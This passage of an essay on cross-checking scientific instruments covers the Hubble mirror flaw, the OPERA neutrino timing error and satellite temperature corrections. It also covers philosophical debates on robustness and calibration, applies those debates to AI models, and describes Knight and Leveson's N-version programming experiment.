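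Nobody made that comparison. Some members of the optical division were worried and told their managers, but nobody outside the division heard about it. The project was over budget, late and under threat of cancellation. NASA had also paid Eastman Kodak to make a spare mirror, which Kodak tested with two null correctors of its own. Project managers could have cross-checked the mirror using the spare or Kodak's instruments, but they saw no risk of a gross error. A full test of the assembled telescope would have cost about as much as its optical system, and they did not consider that a much cruder test would have been enough.

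NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990. Its two high-resolution cameras soon produced the same blur. The telescope was supposed to concentrate 70% of a star's light within a radius of 0.1 arcseconds, but the light spread over 0.7 arcseconds. A fault in one camera could not explain the blur in both, so engineers suspected the mirrors that supplied their light. If the smaller, secondary mirror had been the wrong shape, stars would also have had comet-like tails. The images showed almost no such tails, which suggested that the main mirror was at fault.

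The inquiry began on 2 July, and investigators found the test equipment almost exactly as workers had left it in 1982. On 22 July they repeated the inverse corrector test. The fringes were virtually identical to those in a June 1982 photograph found in an employee's notebook, so the equipment had not shifted since. They then considered whether someone had put a lens in backwards, used the wrong glass or set the wrong spacing. Measurements of the lens and two spares ruled out the first two explanations. According to The Harvard Crimson, investigators discovered the spacing error in early August. Optical and mechanical measurements both gave an error of about 1.3 mm, where the design allowed 0.01 mm.

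The error probably came from a metal rod that technicians used to set the distance. They located the end of the rod with a beam of light, but the beam seems to have bounced off a cap fitted over the end, where some of the non-reflective coating had broken away. The lens then would not reach the position it was supposed to be in, so the technicians added spacers, which should have been another warning. Investigators found the fault about five weeks after the inquiry started, and more than nine years after the first bent fringes.

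### The OPERA neutrinos

The OPERA detector, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos sent from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, about 730 km away. Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. In September 2011, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues) reported that the neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Light takes about 2.4 million nanoseconds for the journey, so the neutrinos seemed to travel 0.0025% faster than light, which the theory of relativity does not allow.

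OPERA could not time each neutrino separately, because CERN sent out protons in pulses lasting 10,500 nanoseconds and a neutrino could have come from any part of a pulse. The team recorded the shape of each pulse, added the shapes together and found the time shift needed to fit the sum to the 16,111 neutrinos it had detected. The stated uncertainties, 6.9 nanoseconds for chance variation and 7.4 for systematic error, combine to about 10 nanoseconds, a sixth of the discrepancy.

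Earlier measurements did not settle the matter. The American experiment MINOS had measured neutrinos exceeding the speed of light by 0.0051 ± 0.0029%, which was compatible both with OPERA's result and with the speed of light. Neutrinos from a star that exploded in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion. At OPERA's apparent speed, they would have arrived about four years before the light. But these neutrinos had far less energy than CERN's, so a physicist could suppose that only energetic neutrinos exceeded the speed of light.

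The team had already cross-checked much of its equipment. Surveyors had measured the distance to within 20 cm, and it would have taken an error of about 18 metres to explain the result. Swiss metrologists had calibrated the satellite timing receivers at each end. German metrologists had then compared the receivers using a portable device and found a difference of only 2.3 nanoseconds, which the team corrected for.

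In the autumn CERN sent much shorter pulses so that OPERA could time neutrinos individually, and they again seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early. Mitchell gives replication, theory and agreement between different instruments as grounds for trusting an instrument. This replication ruled out a mistake in the statistical analysis, but it used the same clock and cables at Gran Sasso as the first test, so it could not rule out a fault in them.

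Physicists responded by proposing new theories and questioning the timing. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that faster-than-light neutrinos should lose most of their energy on the way. ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, found no sign of such a loss. This was evidence against the result, but it did not show what was wrong with OPERA.

The team inspected the equipment during the winter shutdown and found two faults, which CERN announced in February 2012. A badly fitted connector on the optical fibre that carried the time signal to OPERA's main clock had delayed the signal, which made neutrinos appear early. An oscillator in the timing system was running at the wrong rate, which made them appear late and hid part of the connector's effect. *Neutrinos not so fast?* (di Bene, 2012), a message to a mailing list for clock enthusiasts, passes on a CERN physicist's explanation that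 the loose connection weakened the signal, which therefore took longer to reach the level that triggered the receiver. This account is second-hand, but it explains how a poor connection could cause a steady delay instead of an intermittent one.

A comparison with a neighbouring detector, LVD, helped date the fault. Particles from cosmic rays occasionally pass horizontally through the mountain and cross both detectors. The time between the two signals should stay the same from year to year. In 2012, the LVD and OPERA teams went through their records and found that it had shifted by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds between August 2008 and December 2011, then returned to its earlier value. Either clock could have caused the shift, but it ended when OPERA's staff repaired their connector.

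In March 2012, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam* that seven neutrinos from the short pulses had arrived 0.3 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 9.0. ICARUS had timed the same beam over nearly the same distance as OPERA, so its result suggested that the error lay in equipment only OPERA used.

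When Adam and colleagues corrected their paper in July 2012, the early arrival shrank to 6.5 nanoseconds, well within the uncertainty. CERN had sent another series of short pulses in May, and OPERA, ICARUS, LVD and a fourth detector, Borexino, all measured speeds compatible with that of light. In a follow-up paper on the May pulses, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012) put the difference from light's arrival time at OPERA at 0.6 nanoseconds, with a systematic uncertainty of 3.0. The team found the loose connector within five months of publishing the original result, after it had been loose for more than three years.

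### Satellite temperature records

Since late 1978, American weather satellites have measured microwaves from oxygen in the atmosphere. Warmer oxygen gives off stronger microwaves, so scientists can calculate the temperature of a thick layer of air from their strength. Roy Spencer and John Christy published the first long temperature record from these measurements in 1990. They estimated that its monthly global values were precise to about 0.01°C, and the record showed no clear warming.

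In *Nature* in 1998, Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel summarized the conflict between satellite and surface thermometer records. From 1979 to 1995, the satellite record showed the lowest few kilometres of air cooling by 0.05°C per decade, while the thermometers showed the surface warming by about 0.13°C per decade. The difference of 0.18°C per decade adds up to about 0.3°C over the 17 years.

Some scientists blamed the surface record, for instance because growing cities warm the thermometers in them. Others thought both records might be right, since the air a few kilometres up does not have to warm at the same rate as the ground. Weather balloons, which carry thermometers through the layer of air that the satellites measure, also showed little warming.

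Nobody could inspect a satellite in orbit, so researchers had to look for errors in how scientists converted its signals into temperatures. Wentz and Schabel found one in the treatment of altitude. To isolate the lowest layer of the atmosphere, Spencer and Christy combined inner views, which looked almost straight down, with outer views, which looked towards the sides. In effect, they multiplied the average temperature from the inner views by four and subtracted three times the average from the outer views. Thin air gradually slows a satellite and lowers its orbit, which makes the outer views slightly less slanted, so they pick up more radiation from warmer air lower down.

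Suppose a lower orbit raises the outer average by 0.05°C and the inner average by 0.01°C, although the air hasn't changed. The calculated temperature changes by 4 × 0.01 − 3 × 0.05 = −0.11°C, a false cooling more than twice as large as either original error. Correcting for the lower orbits changed the trend from −0.05°C to +0.07°C per decade. Spencer and Christy accepted the correction, but they also found errors in the opposite direction, so their published trend rose by much less.

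The time of day at which the satellites pass overhead also drifts. One that crosses the equator at two in the afternoon when new may cross it several hours later in the day after a few years. Air usually cools late in the afternoon, so the drift can look like a change in climate. Scientists correct for this by estimating how temperature varies over the day. Carl Mears and Wentz, of the company Remote Sensing Systems, reported in *Science* in 2005 that their correction for the tropics had the opposite sign to Spencer and Christy's. With the new correction, the measured warming of the tropical air was about the same as that of the surface.

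Spencer and Christy agreed that they had made a mistake. Their revised record showed 0.123°C of warming per decade from late 1978 to July 2005, instead of 0.088°C. That was still less than the roughly 0.19°C that Mears and Wentz obtained from the same satellites.

The balloons had a different fault. Sunlight warms the sensor as well as the air around it, and manufacturers had improved the shielding over the years. The error in daytime readings therefore shrank over time, which looked like cooling. Steven Sherwood and colleagues revealed this in 2005 by comparing day and night readings from the same stations. The sun cannot heat a sensor at night, so a change in the gap between day and night readings was evidence of a changing instrument error. Balloons and satellites had agreed earlier because unrelated errors happened to bias both in the same direction.

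A United States government review concluded in 2006 that the corrections had removed the serious conflict between surface and satellite records globally, though not entirely in the tropics. The satellite records still differ from one another. In 2017 Spencer and Christy revised their record to show less warming, while Mears and Wentz revised theirs to show more. Part of the difference dates from around 2000, when measurements from two satellites, NOAA-14 and NOAA-15, diverged. Spencer and Christy decided that NOAA-14 was at fault and left out its later data. Mears and Wentz saw no good reason to favor either satellite and kept the data from both.

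By the mid-2020s, Spencer and Christy's record showed warming of roughly 0.15°C per decade since 1979, compared with about 0.2°C both in the Remote Sensing Systems record and at the surface. Other comparisons have not settled which satellite record is better. Mears and Wentz found that water vapour over tropical oceans, which increases as air warms, suggested that even their record might show too little warming there. But in 2023 Cheng-Zhi Zou and colleagues at the United States weather agency NOAA revised the warming in their separate record downwards, bringing it closer to Spencer and Christy's.

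### How people identified the faulty instrument

Regnault came closest to identifying a fault from disagreement alone. He could reject mercury thermometers because they disagreed with each other, without deciding which was wrong. The same reasoning would not have helped Perkin-Elmer, which had only one reflective corrector, and a second with the same misplaced lens would have agreed with the first.

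The reflective corrector was involved in both disagreements over Hubble's mirror, so it was the likely source of the error. Physical inspection confirmed this and showed how large the error was, which engineers needed to know to design corrective optics. In the OPERA case, the result from a second detector, ICARUS, made a fault in OPERA much more likely, but an inspection was needed to trace it to the connector. ICARUS had recorded only seven neutrinos, and physicists trusted its result partly because it agreed with relativity. If ICARUS had reported faster-than-light neutrinos and OPERA had not, many would probably have suspected ICARUS first.

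Adding balloons as a third instrument at first made the satellite problem worse. In the mid-1990s, a majority vote among surface thermometers, satellites and balloons would have rejected the surface record, which needed the least correction. Researchers made progress by working out how a particular fault would change the readings and then checking for that pattern, such as a false cooling that grew as the orbit fell. They have not yet found a pattern that persuades both teams about NOAA-14 and NOAA-15.

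The instruments' stated precision did not reliably show which one to trust. Perkin-Elmer expected the reflective corrector to be accurate to 0.01 wave, but its error was about forty times as large. OPERA's team estimated its systematic uncertainty at 7.4 nanoseconds, but the faults amounted to about 50 nanoseconds. Spencer and Christy's figure of 0.01°C measured how closely satellites agreed from month to month, but not whether their readings drifted together over the years. Uncertainty estimates cover the errors their makers have thought of, which don't usually include a loose connector or a chipped coating.

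A successful cross-check gives little evidence about parts it does not test. OPERA's metrologists confirmed the link between the timing receivers, but the fault lay between one receiver and the detector. ICARUS was a better check because it had its own equipment for that part of the system.

### What case histories cannot show

We know about these four cases because somebody eventually found the error. Errors that nobody finds leave no case histories, so a collection of cases can't show how often cross-checks fail. If 100 laboratories each had a serious fault and cross-checks exposed 20 of them, historians could describe 20 successes. They could describe just as many if 1,000 laboratories had faults and cross-checks exposed 20, although the detection rate would be 2% instead of 20%.

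Famous cases also tend to involve errors with dramatic consequences. OPERA's team searched its cables because the result contradicted relativity. If the connector had delayed the signal by only 5 nanoseconds, the result would have been within the stated uncertainty, and the team would have had little reason to look for a fault. Other detectors may have had faults of that size that nobody noticed.

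False alarms are missing from the record too. Perkin-Elmer's staff were wrong to blame their test devices in 1981, but engineers often blame a test device correctly, and those occasions rarely lead to an inquiry. Without knowing how many there are, nobody can judge from the Hubble case how often a surprising test result deserves a full investigation. Allen's board acknowledged that its judgements benefited from hindsight. It also stopped looking for less likely causes once it had agreed on the spacing error, as most investigators do once they find a fault that explains the damage.

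Two searches of the same equipment can give a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. If one inspector finds 30 faults, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, the second inspector found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If the second inspector also found 40% of all the faults, there are about 20/0.4 = 50 in total. The inspectors have found 38 different faults, so about 12 remain. But this assumes that they search independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If both tend to notice the same obvious faults and miss the same subtle ones, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

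A more direct method is to plant known faults and count how many the cross-check finds. If it finds 35 out of 50, it catches about 70% of faults like those, but the rate may differ for kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

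## Why agreement between instruments counts as evidence, and the objections

In May 2012, measurements from four neutrino detectors under the same mountain agreed, and physicists stopped worrying that neutrinos might travel faster than light. All four detectors could still have shared an error. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1980s about when such agreement is good evidence despite that possibility, and more recently about whether the same reasoning applies to AI models.

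### The argument from coincidence

People had good reason to distrust early microscopes. The lenses smeared fine detail and surrounded it with coloured blur, and in 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. Biologists were still debating in the 1860s whether the globules they saw were part of living tissue. The globules turned out to be artefacts of the instrument or of the specimen's preparation.

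*Microscopes*, a chapter of the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, describes how his teacher Richard Skaer tested a suspected artefact. An electron microscope, which passes a beam of electrons through a thin slice of material, showed small dots in blood platelets. Skaer mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them through the electron microscope. He then treated them with a fluorescent stain and photographed them again through a microscope that records the stain's glow, using the letters to find the same piece of platelet. He had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts, but within five minutes he knew he was wrong, because they appeared in the same places in both pictures.

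Hacking argues that passing electrons through a slice and making a stain glow are unrelated physical processes. If each had created its own dots, it would be a "preposterous coincidence" for the dots to line up repeatedly. If each picture were divided into 100 small patches and five of them contained a dot, two random patterns would match about once in 75 million tries.

This calculation covers only artefacts that arise separately in the two microscopes. Skaer photographed the same slices twice, so if slicing had made material in the platelets clump, both microscopes could have shown the clumps. Suppose he initially thought there was a 45% chance that the dots were real, a 45% chance that the electron microscope had created them, and a 10% chance that slicing had. The matching pictures practically eliminate the electron microscope as the cause. The other two possibilities are still in the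 ratio 45 to 10, so the chance that the dots are real rises to 82%. Photographing the same slices with a third and a fourth microscope would not raise it further, but preparing fresh platelets in a different way might. Hacking concludes only that the dots are not an artefact of the electron microscope, and he accepts that people who rely on such agreement will sometimes be wrong.

He also argues that users don't need a correct theory of an instrument to trust it. Physicists first explained the images from the field emission microscope as shadows of molecules, and later as diffraction, the bending of waves around an obstacle. They accepted the images throughout.

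Hacking's second argument is based on the metal grids. Manufacturers draw a large lettered grid in ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. A dozen kinds of microscope then show the letters that the manufacturers drew, and Hacking finds it absurd to suppose that all the microscopes are wrong in the same way. Bas van Fraassen, who thinks science never obliges anyone to believe in things too small to see, objected that this argument assumes the shrinking worked. Hacking says that people can check the manufacturing with a microscope, but this is circular if they doubt the microscope. However, a manufacturer can shrink the grid in stages and check the early stages by eye, so a sceptic would have to explain why a process that works at every visible size fails at sizes just too small to see.

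William Wimsatt generalized this kind of reasoning in 1981 under the name robustness. A result is robust if it can be detected, measured or derived in several independent ways. He meant this to cover much more than microscopes, including conclusions that follow from several theoretical models with different simplifications. The examples of scientific practice in Wimsatt (1994) include rejecting artefacts and debugging programs.

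Wimsatt also warned about methods that only look independent. Designers of new IQ tests chose questions partly because the results agreed with those of older tests. Even if the new and old tests share no questions, their agreement is weak evidence that either measures intelligence, because the designers selected for that agreement.

### The mesosome

In the 1950s, microscopists began to see a bag of folded membrane, later named the mesosome, inside certain bacteria. Biologists suggested that it helped cells divide or release energy from food. To prepare bacteria for an electron microscope, microscopists usually soaked them in a chemical fixative, removed the water, set them in plastic and cut thin slices. Laboratories varied the details and kept finding mesosomes for about 15 years.

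In the late 1960s and the 1970s, several groups compared chemically fixed bacteria with quickly frozen ones. The frozen cells had fewer and smaller mesosomes, and some had none. In 1983 Jacques Dubochet and colleagues examined bacteria frozen in their own water, without fixative or stain, and found no mesosomes. Most microbiologists concluded that the chemicals had damaged the cell membrane and made it fold. These comparisons were in effect a perturbation test. A change in preparation should not alter what was in the living cell, so a structure that depended on the fixative was probably an artefact.

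The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that this episode counts against robustness. Various techniques had agreed on something that did not exist, and in his view microscopists did not use robustness to decide between the conflicting observations. Culp replied in *Defending Robustness* (1994) that robustness gives the right answer when properly applied. Many of the techniques that showed mesosomes depended on the same assumption, that fixation preserves a cell as it was. They therefore provided much less independent support than their number suggested, and the stronger body of evidence was against the mesosome.

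Robert Hudson rejected both views in 1999. He thought microbiologists had worked out which procedure was least likely to disturb the cell and believed its results, an approach he calls reliable process reasoning. For example, fast freezing gives membranes little time to rearrange themselves, while a fixative acts slowly enough to let them. On this account, the number of techniques that agree hardly matters.

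Rasmussen's objection is strongest for someone working in 1965, who had no good way of knowing that fixation was the step that mattered. Culp's division of the techniques is easy to make today because later experiments revealed the fault. Agreement still has value, but anyone who relies on it needs some of the knowledge Hudson describes, at least enough to tell which steps the methods share. Agreement is most useful when people know that two methods work differently but don't know how reliable either one is. This was roughly Skaer's position, but not that of a microbiologist comparing two fixatives.

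### The experimenters' regress

Trusting a result because a reliable process produced it raises a further problem, because people often judge whether a process is reliable by its results. They consider an instrument good if it gives the right result, but when they don't know the right result, they need a good instrument to find it. The sociologist Harry Collins called this circularity the experimenters' regress in his 1985 book *Changing Order*.

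His main example is an early search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that two large aluminium cylinders about 1,000 km apart had vibrated at the same moments more often than chance would explain. The distance made a local disturbance such as a passing lorry an unlikely cause. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Their results counted against Weber only if their detectors worked, and physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should find anything. Collins concluded that experiments alone could not have ended the argument, and that physicists ended it partly through social means such as persuasion and reputation. Rasmussen saw the same circularity in the mesosome research.

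The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that calibration breaks the circle. To test a new spectrometer, an instrument that separates light into its colours, a physicist can point it at glowing hydrogen, whose pattern of colours is well known. If the spectrometer gets that pattern wrong, nobody should trust its reading of an unknown gas. Weber's critics similarly fed electrical pulses of known strength into their cylinders. Their detectors picked up the pulses, and Weber's method of analysis was much worse at finding them than the critics' own method.

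Weber answered that real gravitational waves might have a different form from the pulses. Collins generalised this reply, arguing that calibration assumes the known signal resembles the unknown one, and that scientists can always dispute the resemblance. But Franklin had further evidence in this case, because the critics had also analysed their own data by Weber's method and still found nothing. Weber had also once reported simultaneous vibrations in his own recordings and another group's. Because of a confusion over time zones, he had compared recordings made four hours apart, so his analysis had produced a signal where there could not have been one.

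I think Franklin is right about Weber, because the critics had reasons for doubting his analysis that did not depend on whether gravitational waves exist. But Collins is right that no rule determines how closely a test signal must resemble the real thing. His regress is a more serious problem when nobody can produce anything like the phenomenon they are looking for.

Later gravitational-wave researchers could imitate a real signal well. In 2010 a small team secretly moved the mirrors of the LIGO detectors in the United States as a passing wave would, and the analysts found the signal before anyone told them it was fake. This was good evidence that LIGO could detect such a wave. It detected a real one five years later.

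### What a calibration has to achieve

The philosopher Eran Tal gave a more exact account of calibration in 2017, which Mitchell draws on in her argument about AI. Tal requires the results of different measurements to agree within their stated uncertainties, and those uncertainties to come from an adequate model of each measuring process. Such a model describes how the instrument produces its reading and what could disturb it.

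The neutrino measurements show why both requirements matter. OPERA's original result differed from ICARUS's by 60.4 nanoseconds, while their stated uncertainties combine to about 14, so the two results did not agree. OPERA's team could have removed the conflict by raising its stated uncertainty to 60 nanoseconds. But nothing the team knew about the equipment justified that figure, and Tal's demand for a model rules out choosing an uncertainty just to produce agreement. The makers of the Hubble mirror failed the same requirement by claiming too small an uncertainty for a null corrector whose lens spacing they had not checked.

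According to Tal, measurements that meet both requirements reflect the object rather than the peculiarities of one instrument, so they should also predict, within known limits, what other kinds of instrument will read. Hasok Chang, drawing on the history of thermometers, instead recommends making as few assumptions as possible, as Regnault did when he compared thermometers only with others of their own type. Tal allows any number of assumptions as long as different instruments depend on different ones.

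Tal's requirements explain what someone claims when they call an instrument calibrated, but they don't provide a way to be certain that the claim is true, because it depends on the model being adequate. OPERA's physicists thought their model was adequate until they found the loose connector.

### Is an AI model another instrument?

Mitchell thinks scientists should judge AI models by the norms they already use for instruments. She compares the models with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, which can reveal a protein's shape. A strong magnet lines up the protein's hydrogen nuclei, a radio pulse knocks them out of line, and they give off radio waves as they return. Neighbouring atoms shift these waves slightly, so scientists can calculate distances and angles between atoms and work out the structure.

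Mitchell gives three grounds for trusting the result. Physicists have a theory of how nuclei respond to magnets, and the theory doesn't favour one protein structure over another. Laboratories can also repeat the measurement. In 1941 a physicist reported NMR signals from hydrogen in water but couldn't repeat them reliably, and the method gained acceptance only after two American laboratories succeeded in 1946. Finally, other instruments give the same answer. In 1970 Kurt Wüthrich showed that NMR and X-rays could give similar structures for a protein, although the protein was in solution for NMR and in a crystal for X-rays.

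Applied to AI, the theory would explain why a particular way of training suits a particular kind of problem. Other researchers would repeat the training and compare the results with those of different methods. Mitchell cites a 2018 report in *Science* about researchers who wanted to compare a new algorithm with an established one but could not reproduce the established one's performance. The report called this a crisis, and she takes the word as a sign that AI researchers already accept replication as a norm. She claims only that the norms apply and leaves open how well any given model meets them.

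The strongest point in her favour is that every instrument is opaque at some level. A scientist can explain an NMR machine in smaller and smaller steps, but the explanation eventually ends, and beyond that point only the stability of the results supports trust in the machine. Hacking's microscopists trusted their images even though the theory of how those images formed was wrong, so an unexplained neural network, a program that learns numerical settings from examples, need not be a special case.

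Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that it is one. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, but he finds that none of the familiar justifications fits.

Models that do equally well on a test can behave very differently afterwards, so a good test record isn't enough reason to trust one. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of a network to detect eye disease, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies performed about equally well on the usual test images but varied more on images from a type of camera that wasn't represented in the training data. Some kinds of data also have so many possible unusual cases that even a large test set misses most of them.

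Duede then divides instruments into the physically mediated and the theoretically mediated. A Geiger counter is physically mediated, because radiation knocks electrons loose in a gas and they set off a measurable electric charge. People can rely on such an instrument without understanding it, as early astronomers relied on lenses before they had an adequate theory of optics, because the physical process works the same way every time. A computer simulation is theoretically mediated, because it follows a procedure that people designed from known principles and could in theory carry out by hand. A neural network has no direct physical link to the thing it describes, so its reliability can't come from one. People can inspect its arithmetic, but nobody can state the general rules that the arithmetic carries out, or when those rules apply.

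Duede also rejects the comparison with human experts. A physicist may accept a theorem on a respected mathematician's word, but only because somebody has been able to check the proof. He argues that even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them. Researchers instead change the input and see how the output changes, which is not how they evaluate a colleague's argument. He thinks such experiments may eventually justify relying on networks, but in a new way that philosophers haven't yet worked out.

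This argument is weaker for answers that people can check directly. If a language model writes a valid mathematical proof, a mathematician can verify it line by line without knowing how the model produced it. Duede says that opacity stops mattering when scientists can verify an output independently. His argument concerns outputs that scientists accept because the model produced them.

He deals with calibration only in a footnote, arguing that networks are mathematical functions and not physical devices. I don't find that sufficient, because once training stops, a network's settings are as fixed as the properties of mercury, and engineers can compare its outputs with known cases. The more important difference between a network and a thermometer is what engineers can infer about cases that fall between those they have tested. A thermometer that is accurate at 20°C and 30°C is very probably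 accurate at 25°C, because mercury expands smoothly. Nobody has an equally good reason to assume that a network that reads two types of scan correctly will also correctly read a third that a doctor would place between them.

### Instruments that learn

Recent work makes it harder to draw a sharp line between AI and other instruments. John Norton's *Experience Generalized* (2025) argues that an observation gets its authority from an unbroken physical connection to the thing observed, whether or not a human eye takes part. One example is ptychography, in which a microscope records many overlapping views of an object. The pictures are a blur to a human viewer, but a computer can combine them into a sharp image. Specialists admit that depending so completely on an algorithm unnerves many scientists. By Duede's standards, however, the image is fairly easy to justify, because the algorithm follows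 known optics. It would be harder to justify if the program had learned from examples what such objects usually look like, since it might then add a plausible detail that was not there.

Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, examines instruments that do learn in this way, such as programs that measure physical properties from images. In a traditional instrument, designers fix the relation between signal and reading in advance. In a learned one, that relation depends on the training examples, who labelled them and what the training rewarded, so these become part of the measuring procedure. Two such instruments with the same name can measure a quantity in systematically different ways.

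Her argument challenges all the usual safeguards. A calibration may hold only for data like those in the test. Replication is hard to interpret because two systems that seem identical may have had different training data or software updates. A single confidence score can combine ordinary noise with the effects of a bad model or unfamiliar input, though these call for different responses. That is a particular problem for Tal's account, which requires uncertainties to come from an adequate model of the measuring process. Doctors who use a program to read scans often have no access to its training data, so they cannot easily judge whether its stated uncertainty is adequate.

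Žliobaitė still considers calibration and replication essential, so her position is closer to Mitchell's than her criticisms might suggest. Her paper describes ways learned instruments could mislead their users, but it is a conceptual analysis with no measurements, so it doesn't show how often they do.

### Evidence that would bear on the dispute

Mitchell and Duede agree that scientists can have good reason to trust an AI model, so one model's success or failure wouldn't decide between them. A better test is whether calibration carries over to new conditions. Suppose engineers test a scan-reading network at five hospitals and use the results to predict a range for its error rate at each of 20 others, with the ranges meant to be correct 95% of the time. If about 19 are correct, and the same holds for other networks and tasks, the ordinary norms for instruments work for these models. If only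 12 are correct, and nobody can tell beforehand which hospitals will be exceptions, Duede has the better case.

NMR and X-rays support each other because they have different sources of error. Two networks, however, may have learned from much the same data, and there is evidence that AI models share errors, so the value of their agreement needs to be tested. Researchers could compare pairs of networks trained on the same data with pairs trained on different data, using an answer key to find out how often each pair agrees on a wrong answer. If different data and designs make such agreement rare, Mitchell's norm of convergence can be met in practice. If they make little difference, agreement between networks may come from shared errors, as it did with different ways of fixing bacteria.

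Duede's view also implies that understanding a network's general rules would provide something that testing can't. Researchers could check this by asking two teams to predict where the same network will fail, giving both teams the network's test results but letting only the second study its internal workings. If the second team predicted failures no better than the first, then either the network's opacity matters less than he believes or the tools for studying it are not yet good enough to tell.

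## Experiments with independently written programs

Programs are easier to study than microscopes or neutrino detectors, because a researcher can run dozens of them on the same million inputs and count how often two fail together. Researchers first did this on a large scale in the 1980s, with programs that students, working separately, had written to the same specification. In 2026 two groups did it with programs written by AI models.

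### The promise of N-version programming

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1977. It adapts to software an established hardware method in which three identical circuits do the same calculation and a voter passes on the result that at least two of them give. If a component in one circuit wears out, the other two usually still work. Identical copies of a program would all contain the same mistakes, so N-version programming uses separately written versions.

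Voting looked attractive because, if each version fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, a vote of three fails only about three times in a million. Avizienis and a colleague suggested in 1984 that versions could skip the usual verification testing and still form a highly reliable system, perhaps at a lower cost. One proposal was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

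These benefits depended on the versions failing independently, which the early experiments did not test. In two of them, the researchers treated an output as correct whenever both versions agreed on it, so they could not have noticed a shared error.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, designed an experiment to test independence. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified missile-defence system. The program receives up to 100 points representing radar echoes, checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the answers to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no results,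 including the launch decision.

Knight and Leveson took the specification from an earlier experiment and removed the ambiguities that experiment had revealed. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other and answered questions only by email. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the right answers, and a function for comparing decimal numbers to limited precision, so that harmless rounding differences would not look like failures. A finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Each program got a different 200, because testing them all on the same set might have removed the same faults from every program.

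Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. They used a 28th program as the reference, which had been through several million tests in the earlier experiment. They counted a program as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference.

Six of the programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst was right on 99%. But 1,255 inputs caused two or more of them to fail.

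| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

To find how many coincident failures to expect by chance, Knight and Leveson started from each version's failure rate, *p*₁ to *p*₂₇. If failures are independent, the probability *P*₀ that no version fails on an input is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇). A similar formula gives the probability *P*₁ that exactly one fails, so the probability that two or more fail is *P* = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. Their paper does not give the expected count, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* calculates it as 127, about a tenth of the observed number.

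The test statistic measures the gap in standard deviations. With *n* inputs and *K* observed coincident failures,

*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*)) = 100.51.

Anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

Some pairs of versions failed on many of the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Version 20 failed on 936 inputs in total, so if the two versions had failed independently, they would be expected to share about 0.3 failures (323 × 936 / 1,000,000).

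The counts can also be used to work out how much voting would have helped. On average, a single version failed on 702 of the million inputs. At least two versions in a group of three failed together on about 37 inputs, averaged over all 2,925 possible groups. If failures had been independent, that average would have been about 1. Voting would therefore have cut failures to about a nineteenth, which is a large improvement but much smaller than the cut to less than a six-hundredth expected with independent failures.

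### The mistakes that programmers shared

The students made 45 faults, and about half of these involved two or more programs. In one case, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this gives the same answer, but near 0° the cosine hardly changes. The cosines of 1° and 2° are 0.9998 and 0.9994, so a comparison with limited precision can treat two different angles as equal.

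Another shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can detect this from the angle at one of the points, which is 0° if the other two lie on the same side of it and 180° if they lie on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the 180° case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another because the rest of the code was different, but the first program failed whenever the second did.

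Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either fault. One explanation they considered is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, which is the mechanism in Eckhardt and Lee's model. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Another possibility is that compilers and ordinary testing remove careless, individual mistakes more easily than common misconceptions, so finished programs are left with a disproportionate number of shared faults.

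### The critics and the reply

Nearly all the criticism came from Avizienis and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA): John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Four years later, Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis wrote that the results reflected a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA experiments had used students too, although UCLA paid its students to work full-time over a summer. Their versions had an average failure rate of 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an experiment by Kelly, though they acknowledged that Kelly might have chosen difficult inputs. In their experiment, a programmer with more than ten years of professional experience and a student with none made faults that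 caused failures on the same inputs. This is only one case, and nobody had run the experiment with professional teams.

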